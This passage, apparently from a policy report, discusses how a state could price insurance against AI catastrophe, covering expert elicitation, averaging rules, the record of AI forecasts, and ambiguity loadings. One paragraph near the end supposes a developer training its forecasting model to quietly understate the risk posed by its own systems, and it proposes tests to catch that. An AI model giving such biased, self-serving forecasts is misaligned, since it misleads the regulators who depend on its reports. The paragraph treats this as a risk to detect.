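The newer IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a group discussion. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes the steps. Each expert studies the problem alone and submits a private estimate. The group then sees the results and discusses them with a facilitator, and each expert submits a second private estimate. Each estimate includes the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the lowest and highest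 values. The discussion is meant to clear up misreadings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. The organisers can then weight the final estimates equally or by Cooke's scores.

### Representing every informed view

Earthquake engineers developed a different procedure after a dispute about nuclear plants. In the 1980s, two large studies gave very different estimates of the earthquake hazard at the same sites in the eastern United States. In one study, the estimates of a single ground-motion expert out of five accounted for much of the average. According to the NRC, America's nuclear safety regulator, disagreement among experts had led to disagreement over how much shaking a plant should withstand. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the power industry's research institute sponsored a seven-member committee, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), to find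 a better method.

In the SSHAC method, proponents argue for their own models of how faults behave. A separate, small team of evaluators questions them, checks the data and builds a logic tree, in which each branch is a defensible theory with a weight attached. The evaluators have to represent the whole range of informed views, including views they reject, and justify every weight in writing. A peer-review panel follows the work from the start. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* describe the current version of the method.

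An AI panel could give rival theories separate branches, for example on whether safeguards would hold up against a determined state attacker. This protects minority views better than a vote does. But nobody scores the evaluators as Cooke scores his experts, so the branch weights are only as reliable as the arguments for them. A full study can also take years, and the developer would be selling a different model by then.

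### Three premiums from the same five experts

Suppose the panel gives the five yearly probabilities from the earlier example: 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3%. The arithmetic mean is 0.88%, the median is 0.3%, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) is about 0.25%. The table shows the pure premium under each rule, and how it changes if the expert with the lowest or highest estimate drops out.

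| Rule | All five experts | Without the lowest | Without the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $882 million | $1,100 million | $353 million |
| Median | $300 million | $650 million | $200 million |
| Geometric mean | $246 million | $548 million | $132 million |

Switching from the geometric to the arithmetic mean multiplies the premium by 3.6, while removing any one expert changes it by a factor of at most 2.5 with either mean. An agency's choice of mean can therefore affect the premium more than its decision to keep or remove any one expert when vetting the panel.

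The argument for the arithmetic mean is that it sets the premium equal to the state's expected payout. If one of the five experts is right and nobody knows which, each figure has a one-in-five chance of being correct, and the expected yearly payout is their average. A state that charged $300 million would then lose $582 million a year on average. But the most worried expert's figure accounts for 68% of the average. If that expert said 10% instead of 3%, the premium would rise to $2.28 billion.

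The median would not move. Using it protects the premium from a single wild answer but discards information, because the median stays at 0.3% whether the two most worried experts say 1% and 3% or 20% and 30%.

People who estimate rare risks tend to disagree by multiples, and the geometric mean suits this kind of disagreement. If all the experts are estimating the same true probability with random error, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the errors cancel. But a single very low estimate can greatly reduce the result. If the expert with the lowest estimate said 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the premium would fall from $246 million to $98 million, and an estimate of zero would reduce it to zero.

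The choice therefore depends on why the experts disagree. Disagreement about AI catastrophe seems to come more from conflicting theories about what these systems will do than from measurement error, and one of those theories may be right. That favours the arithmetic mean for the pure premium. Whether the state should charge extra because the experts disagree is a separate question. A larger panel may not produce a stable estimate, either. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts make so many extreme errors that an average may never converge.

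### Elicited estimates of AI risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), part of a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, contains the most detailed elicitation on AI so far. It presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as gaining entry or moving through the network, given success at the step before. Experts estimate how each quantity changes as AI systems become able to solve harder benchmark tasks.

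The team gave only one of the nine models to a human panel, the one in which a gang extorts a small company. They approached 43 specialists, and nine accepted. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. The panel worked in two IDEA rounds, with superforecasters running the discussion. The experts differed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline the team had supplied, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

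Breaking a problem into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree, but small errors in the estimates for each step multiply. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 11% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time.

For the other eight models, the team had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. On the one attack that both panels assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times higher than the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

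A state could not use these models to set a premium anyway. They estimate average yearly harm, but the example layer depends on the chance of a loss above $10 billion, which the team says people find hard to judge intuitively. The models also assume that attackers have got past every safeguard, so a developer would get no credit for excellent safeguards. The team suggests adding a factor for the chance that attackers gain full access, which could let premiums differ between developers.

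In a much larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries directly about catastrophes from 24 kinds of risk, over three rounds in late 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The worst level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. Assuming the world carried on as usual, the experts gave that level an average probability of 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

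A 21.0% probability over five years is about 4.6% a year if the risk is spread evenly. On the example layer, that would mean a pure premium of about $4.6 billion, about 50% more than the highest of the five estimates. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They note that forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, though for an event with 800 million deaths instead of one million. The difference in definition therefore explains part of the gap. The experts also disagreed most about this worst level of harm, and their estimates did not converge after three rounds of feedback.

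Participants at a workshop of 22 specialists raised doubts about the whole approach. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well enough to give meaningful estimates. Most current models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Using language models to simulate experts would be cheaper, but the models would be estimating the danger of systems like themselves.

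### When money depends on the answer

None of these panels set a price. Once a panel does, whoever appoints its members has power over the premium. Under the arithmetic mean, replacing the expert who says 3% with one who says 0.1% would save the developer $580 million a year, even if every panelist answered honestly. The law could require an outside body, such as a national academy, to publish criteria for membership, and the agency could then draw names by lot. But a lottery can't correct a skewed pool. Saeri and colleagues let experts nominate themselves, and of the 826 people they invited through channels they could track, 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts in their field.

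The pool of experts is small, and many of them have a stake in the estimates. Many of the Delphi study's contributing authors also sat on its panel, including Trout, whose employer underwrites AI risk, and Murray and Jackson, who build their own risk models. Developers' staff have a motive to guess low, while someone who has spent ten years warning of disaster would be embarrassed to do so. Excluding everyone with a stake or a known opinion would leave few people who understand the subject. SSHAC's division of labour is a better remedy. People with ties or strong commitments can testify as proponents, while evaluators who have disclosed their interests and sold their shares assign the weights.

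Panel members may also exaggerate to move the result in the direction they want. The median offers less protection against this than one might expect. If the expert who believes 1% reports 0.1%, the median drops from 0.3% to 0.1% and the premium falls by $200 million, slightly more than the $180 million it would fall under the arithmetic mean. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest, gives a premium of $467 million for the honest panel, but the same lie lowers it by $300 million. A larger panel is a better defence, since one liar among 50 has little effect under any of these rules. Publishing each estimate with its reasons would help too, though it would let a developer see which experts to lobby.

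The usual way to reward honesty is a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average for people who report what they believe. One example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Suppose a developer believes the yearly risk is 1%. If it reports 1%, its expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01², or 0.009900. If it reports 0.1%, its expected penalty is 0.009981, only 0.000081 higher. The state would have to charge about $11 trillion per point of Brier score to outweigh the $900 million the developer would save if its premium were based on the lower figure. An independent expert has less to gain from lying, but would still wait decades for a meaningful score.

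The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Trout proposes for his survey, can score answers without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Respondents give their own answer and predict everyone else's, and an answer earns a reward if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Answering honestly is the best strategy as long as most others are honest. Trout would fine collusion, reward whistleblowers, and ban participants from polling the experts just before the survey. He concedes that the method needs more testing. Its theory also assumes a large number of respondents, and qualified experts on AI catastrophe are scarce.

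Cooke's seed questions can help protect a panel against incompetent experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that, in a test with panels of language models, weights based on seed questions held up better than equal weights once unreliable members joined. But seed questions measure skill, so a skilled expert can answer them all truthfully and still lie about the probability of a catastrophe.

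Seed questions are hard to write for AI because they should closely resemble the target question, and no AI catastrophe has occurred to ask about. An organiser could ask how many serious incidents developers will report next quarter, or how long a new model will take to break into a test network. But experts who answer such questions well may be little better than others at estimating the probability of events that come once in 300 years. Developers' employees would also have an advantage because they have seen the incident logs and the unreleased models, and their high scores would give extra weight to their views on the catastrophe.

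Organisers can reduce that advantage by giving the whole panel the same confidential data beforehand and by asking about several companies and several steps of an attack. Ten questions about one model test the experts less well than ten about different things, because one surprise could make all the answers wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence between questions. If there are no convincing seed questions, equal weights are easier to defend, because the agency would not be claiming to have measured a skill it cannot test.

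## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Cooke's seed questions test experts on small matters before anyone relies on their judgment about a large one. Forecasters have in effect been taking a similar test on AI since 2022, by making predictions about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics that can now be checked against the outcomes. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. It is harder to say whether they have also underestimated the chance of a catastrophe.

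### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. Participants answered 172 questions in four stages, refining their forecasts in teams and explaining their reasoning in writing, and the institute gave prizes for good arguments. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians.

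| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the catastrophe forecasts come to about 0.03% a year for superforecasters and 0.16% for AI experts. On the $100 billion example layer, the pure premiums would be $28 million and $164 million. Both are minimums, because the layer also covers disasters that kill nobody.

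Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of arguing. The researchers suspect that people look for confirming evidence when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

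Participants and other readers offered plainer explanations in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The discussion took place in written comments, and one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement much concerned with existential risk. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

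The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions it rewarded participants for correctly predicting what others would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 3% for a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for the whole group. The top fifth was only five people, so this is weak evidence for the lower figure. Hadshar adds that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

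### What happened next

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that 38 of the forecasting questions have known outcomes. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad question and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%.

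The forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, and it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports using a panel rather than any one of its members.

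Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, new questions roughly every month. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

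Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on the panel, has scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

| Quantity | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
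| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
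| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | Solution published in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most. He says nobody knew in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. They still had the best record on capability, but it would be awkward for a price-setter to rely on their forecasts because their companies would pay the premium.

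Other evidence suggests that accuracy has varied by subject. Epoch AI's survey *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on FrontierMath and on a test of AI research tasks, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test, which is probably the worst test for an insurer to get wrong. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

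LEAP's newest questions about risk date from May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The experts' figure works out at about 4% a year, but it cannot be used to set the premium on the example layer, because a train crash caused by AI that killed 50 people would count as an event but might not trigger any payment from the layer.

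### AI systems as forecasters

An agency that distrusts human forecasters could ask an AI system instead. The Forecasting Research Institute tests AI forecasters on ForecastBench, which uses questions about data series and questions from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Cassi whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

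Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these systems are being compared with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. A live contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Humans and machines now seem to be about equal on ordinary questions.

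Accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to rare disasters. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench significantly beat the market price it was given with the question, so their accuracy where no market exists is less certain. AI forecasters also share the human blind spot about AI. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

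*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's experiments, reports that 38% of the winning bots in one tournament kept their predictions between a set minimum and maximum, probably because one confident mistake can erase a season's gains. These limits work well for elections, but a bot that never forecasts below 1% would never set a premium below $1 billion for the example layer, however small the risk.

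Google DeepMind and xAI would also have to pay premiums. A developer could train its model to understate the chance that the developer's own systems cause a catastrophe, without distorting its other forecasts. This would not lower the model's ForecastBench score, because no question about such a catastrophe would have resolved. Buying forecasts from a start-up does not remove the problem if the start-up builds its forecaster on a developer's model.

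An agency could test for favouritism by giving the model the same safety file twice, once under its maker's name and once under a rival's. It could also freeze the version it uses before developers learn the questions, and not use any model to help set its own maker's premium. These steps would not catch models that understate the risk from the whole industry, a bias that would benefit every developer. The best bots in the Metaculus tournament spent only about $1.40 per question, so an agency could afford to ask about every step of every scenario in hundreds of different ways. The answers would help it find errors in a human panel's estimate, but it should not let a developer's model set the price.

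### From benchmarks to disasters

The tournament's data offer only limited support for the argument that the most accurate benchmark forecasters understand AI capability best and therefore have the best estimates of the risk.

On all four AI questions, experts gave a higher probability to what happened than superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, so they are closer to one observation than to four, and the typical ratio for a single question is a little under 3 to 1. This is a weak reason to trust the experts somewhat more on AI capability.

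The argument is even weaker when applied to danger rather than capability. The chance of an AI catastrophe is roughly the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause one, multiplied by the chance that it then does. Benchmarks test only the first factor. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labor, or would transform the world just as profoundly. Superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk.

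Very small probabilities are also hard to express. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, their estimates were roughly a million times lower. A change that large would reduce a premium of $1 billion to $1,000. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to the wording of the question, but nobody had tested them.

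### How long it would take to find out

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a disaster at 0.1%, another puts it at 1%, and the state initially considers them equally likely to be right. The probability of a year without a disaster is 0.999 if the first is right and 0.99 if the second is, so each such year multiplies the odds in favor of the lower figure by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. It would take about 331 years without a disaster for those odds to reach 20 to 1.

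| Evidence | Chance that 1% is right | Pure premium on the example layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $550 million |
| 10 clean years | 48% | $530 million |
| 77 clean years | 33% | $400 million |
| 331 clean years | 5% | $143 million |
| A disaster in the first year | 91% | $918 million |

One disaster multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by ten, which cancels the evidence from about 254 years without one. Even if the risk is 0.1% a year, there is a 28% chance of at least one disaster in 331 years. The calculation also assumes that the risk is constant, although the models keep changing.

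Counting smaller incidents would test the two forecasts much sooner. If exactly one serious incident in 100 grew into a catastrophe, one forecaster would expect a serious incident every ten years and the other would expect one every year. A little over three years without any would then favor the lower forecast by 20 to 1. The weakness of this test is that it assumes the ratio of 1 in 100, and only catastrophes could reveal the true ratio. If it were 1 in 1,000, the same number of incidents would imply a tenth of the risk.

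### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating the danger?

Forecasters who expected weaker AI systems may also have expected less dangerous ones. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. By 2100 the figures are 2% and 10%. In a biosecurity study that the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025, experts thought that AI capabilities could make an epidemic two to five times as likely. Most expected AI to cross one of the relevant thresholds after 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025.

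On the other reading, the two errors are mostly unrelated. A forecaster who misjudged how AI would do on a mathematics test can still be right about how well power grids and hospitals would cope with an attack. Employment forecasts held up even though AI became far more capable than expected, because companies change slowly. Harm might lag behind capability in the same way. Some LEAP panellists also expect smaller disasters to prompt stricter rules before a very large one happens.

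The first reading is more convincing about the direction of the error, but it justifies only a limited correction. If we use the LEAP experts' estimates for 2030 and ignore scenarios between slow and rapid progress, a state that gave rapid progress a 25% chance would charge about $70 million a year for this kind of catastrophe alone. If it raised that chance to 75%, it would charge about $170 million, or two and a half times as much. An agency could make this correction every few months as new capability results arrive, but the experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress, would remain untested.

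Cybercrime may allow a partial test, because it causes losses every year. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025, and LEAP's experts expect $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. If AI progresses rapidly but losses stay close to the lower forecast, that would favor the second reading, at least for fraud and hacking. It would be much weaker evidence about engineered pathogens.

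## The extra charge for not knowing the probability

The five estimates for the example layer average 0.88% a year, which gives a pure premium of $882 million. A private insurer would probably want an extra charge, called an ambiguity loading, on top of the pure premium and its expenses, because the experts disagree so widely.

To separate it from the other loadings, imagine that all five experts changed their minds and agreed on 0.88%. The pure premium would stay the same. The insurer would still need an expense loading for staff and inspections, and a volatility loading, since even a perfectly known risk can bring decades of profit followed by a $100 billion loss. Only the ambiguity loading would disappear. (The capital loading would shrink if the insurer had been holding more in case the highest estimate was right.)

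### What insurers say they would charge

Researchers can seldom measure this loading from market prices because it is hard to find two contracts that differ only in ambiguity, so they have asked insurers to price invented risks. For *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992), Hogarth and Kunreuther wrote to 1,165 North American actuaries and received prices from 463. Each actuary advised an imaginary computer maker on a one-year warranty against a fault that costs $100 to repair. The researchers told some actuaries that experts agreed on the probability of the fault. They gave others the same probability as a best estimate, but said that experts disagreed and that the actuaries should have little confidence in it. In some versions faults struck computers at random, and in others a shared flaw meant that either all the computers would fail or none would.

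*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) gives the median answers for 100,000 computers as cover per dollar of premium, which converts to these prices per computer.

| Probability of a fault | Expected cost | Random faults, experts agree | Random faults, experts disagree | Shared flaw, experts agree | Shared flaw, experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
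| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

The shared-flaw case most resembles an AI catastrophe because the insurer pays either all the claims at once or none. At a probability of 1%, disagreement among the experts raised the median price ninefold. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, so the exact multiple is unreliable, but ambiguity raised prices throughout the survey.

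Few of the actuaries had a method for choosing the extra amount. Seventy wrote notes about their reasoning, and 30 of those calculated the expected loss and then gave a higher price without explaining why. One wrote "want 20% hedge", another multiplied by 100/70, and a third used a "conf factor" of 1.25.

Kunreuther and colleagues also questioned underwriters, who decide whether to sell a policy and at what price. They approached 190 insurance companies and received 171 questionnaires from 43 of them. One scenario was an underground tank of toxic chemicals with a 1% chance of a leak costing $1 million, so the expected loss was $10,000. The underwriters asked for an average of $17,500 when they knew both the probability and the size of the loss. They asked for $24,400 when the size of the loss was uncertain, $27,000 when experts disagreed about the probability, and $32,300 when both were in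 doubt. Disagreement about the probability alone added $9,500 to a premium that was already $7,500 above the expected loss.

Expert advice can be uncertain because it is vague or because the experts disagree. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurers to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires, with a claim of $100,000 per home. When two modelling firms agreed on a probability of 1%, the average premium for one year was $1,281. It was 25% higher when both firms gave a range of 0.5 to 2%, and 30% higher when one firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%. The difference between the premiums for vague and conflicting advice could have been due to chance.

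Much of this increase may not be an ambiguity loading. The midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer that averaged the two would also charge 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but subtracted an expected loss of $1,125 instead of the $1,250 that the midpoint implies. With the right figure, the average margin over expected loss is $857 for vague advice and $823 for conflicting advice, against $632 when the firms agreed. As a share of expected loss, the margin barely changes (69%, 66% and 63%).

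The older surveys avoid this problem because they told insurers to keep the same best estimate. But all the prices were hypothetical, and most people approached for the older surveys never replied. There is good evidence that insurers charge extra for ambiguity, but poor evidence of how much extra they would charge for AI.

### Why disagreement might cost an insurer money

An ambiguity loading is hard to justify for a single policy. Suppose several experts give probabilities pᵢ, the insurer gives them weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and the policy pays L. The expected loss is

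Σ wᵢ pᵢ L = p̄L,

where p̄ is the weighted average. An insurer whose experts all agreed on p̄ would have the same expected loss. In Hogarth and Kunreuther's example, one expert says 0.1 and the other says 0.3, and the insurer trusts them equally. The policy then pays with probability 0.2, exactly as it would if both had said 0.2. An insurer needs some other reason to charge more.

One reason is that a mistake about the probability affects every policy at once. If the insurer sells two such policies, the chance of paying both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 when it knows the probability. When it doesn't, the chance is the average of 0.01 and 0.09, or 0.05. For m policies that each pay 1, the variance of the total payout is

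m p̄(1 − p̄) + m(m − 1)s²,

where s² is the variance of the experts' estimates. The second term comes entirely from their disagreement and grows roughly with the square of the number of policies. With 100 policies, it raises the variance from 16 to 115.

A state that renewed the example layer every year would face the same problem over time. If it knew that the yearly probability was 0.88%, its chance of paying out the whole layer in two or more of the next ten years would be 0.33%. If it knew only that one of the five estimates was right, the chance would be 0.78%, although the expected payout would be the same.

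Correlated error cannot explain the highest prices in the warranty survey, though. A shared flaw makes 100,000 warranties behave like a single policy, so ambiguity should not have changed the price. The actuaries seem to have disliked ambiguity itself, or to have feared blame. Hogarth and Kunreuther note that actuaries must justify their prices to underwriters, and that caution is easy to justify. They also mention the winner's curse, in which the insurer whose experts underestimated the risk offers the lowest price and wins the business. Each insurer therefore has a reason to add a margin.

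Dietz and Walker (2017), in *Ambiguity and Insurance*, trace the loading to the insurer's need to stay solvent. Their insurer maximises profit but must keep its probability of ruin below a limit, such as 1 in 200 a year. Its minimum price for a new policy is

expected loss + y × (capital needed with the policy − capital needed without it),

where y is the yearly cost of capital. If the estimates of ruin disagree, the insurer gives some weight to the highest and the rest to the lowest, and the more it dislikes ambiguity, the more weight the highest gets. Ambiguity changes the price through the capital and leaves the expected loss alone.

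Suppose an insurer's only business is covering the example layer. If all its experts put the probability at 0.4%, the pure premium is $400 million and the 1-in-200 limit requires no capital, because the disaster is rarer than that. If half say 0.1% and half say 0.7%, the average is still 0.4%, but an insurer that plans for the higher figure must hold the full $100 billion. At a capital cost of 10% a year, that adds $10 billion to the premium. Real insurers spread capital over many risks, so the effect is usually much smaller. For example, 15 hurricane models give different estimates for a portfolio of about 5 million Florida homes. The premium is $11.3 billion if the highest and lowest estimates get equal weight, and $13.6 billion if the highest gets all the weight.

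### The weighted worst-case rule

A state that wants an ambiguity loading without calculating capital could use a simpler rule, averaging its best estimate with the worst one. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, traces this idea to a 1961 paper by Daniel Ellsberg, who showed that people prefer bets with known odds. If the weight on the worst estimate is w, the state charges as if the probability were

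(1 − w) × mean + w × highest estimate.

For the five experts, a weight of 25% gives 0.75 × 0.882% + 0.25 × 3%, or 1.41%. This raises the premium from $882 million to $1.41 billion.

| Weight on the worst estimate | Probability used | Premium | Ambiguity loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88% | $0.88 billion | none |
| 10% | 1.09% | $1.09 billion | $0.21 billion |
| 25% | 1.41% | $1.41 billion | $0.53 billion |
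| 50% | 1.94% | $1.94 billion | $1.06 billion |
| 100% | 3.00% | $3.00 billion | $2.12 billion |

The rule gives the most worried expert a lot of power. At a weight of 25%, that expert's estimate gets 40% of the total weight, counting its share of the mean. If they left the panel, the premium would fall to $514 million, so a developer would save almost $900 million a year by getting them removed, compared with $529 million under the plain mean.

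A developer might also pay for the same uncertainty more than once. Kunreuther and colleagues warn that an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer may each add something for ambiguity without knowing that the others have done so. If an expert, an agency and a finance ministry each added 25%, the premium would almost double. The agency should ask its experts for average estimates with nothing added for ambiguity, then add any extra charge once, in public.

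### Whether a state should charge it

Weil (2026), a law professor who wants private insurers to verify developers' safety, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the loading would do some good as a "tax on opacity and misalignment". Developers whose systems are hard to evaluate would pay more, which would give them a reason to invest in evaluations, monitoring and containment.

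The incentive to disclose could be large. Suppose a developer can prove, by opening its records, that its true risk is 0.3%. Under the plain mean, its premium would fall from $882 million to $300 million. With a 25% weight on the worst estimate, it would fall from $1.41 billion to the same $300 million, so the saving nearly doubles.

However, opacity differs from misalignment. A developer whose records indicate a 2% risk would pay $2 billion if it disclosed them and $1.41 billion if it didn't, so it would withhold them. The agency could respond by treating nondisclosure as a sign of higher risk. If every developer with a risk below 1.41% discloses, the rest must be riskier than that, and the agency should raise its best estimate of their risk. The agency can make the same inference when the state charges only the mean, so a state can get much of Weil's incentive without an ambiguity loading.

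Weil is also writing about losses that private insurers can pay. He concedes that extreme, very unlikely catastrophes would hardly affect an insurer's premium, because the insurer would go bankrupt before paying for them. Most of the example layer is beyond what insurers can cover, so the state would have to add the surcharge deliberately.

Most of a private insurer's reasons for the loading don't apply to a state. If the law requires every developer to buy cover from the state, there is no winner's curse. A $100 billion loss is about $300 per American, and the US government could borrow the money after the event instead of holding it in reserve. Bradley argues that rare and very ambiguous catastrophes may be uninsurable unless public bodies, which can be less averse to ambiguity, take on part of the loss. A state that charged the same loading as a private insurer would give up part of that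 advantage.

Leaking fuel tanks offer a precedent. Most private insurers avoided them, so American states set up funds to cover the owners. Kunreuther and colleagues cite an estimate that the funds' implied premiums were about a tenth of what commercial insurers would charge. Some of that gap was probably a subsidy, because taxes on gasoline distributors helped pay for the funds. A state's ability to spread losses is also limited, because an AI catastrophe could damage the economy just when the government needed to borrow. This limit would exist even if everyone knew the probability, so it justifies a volatility loading rather than an ambiguity loading.

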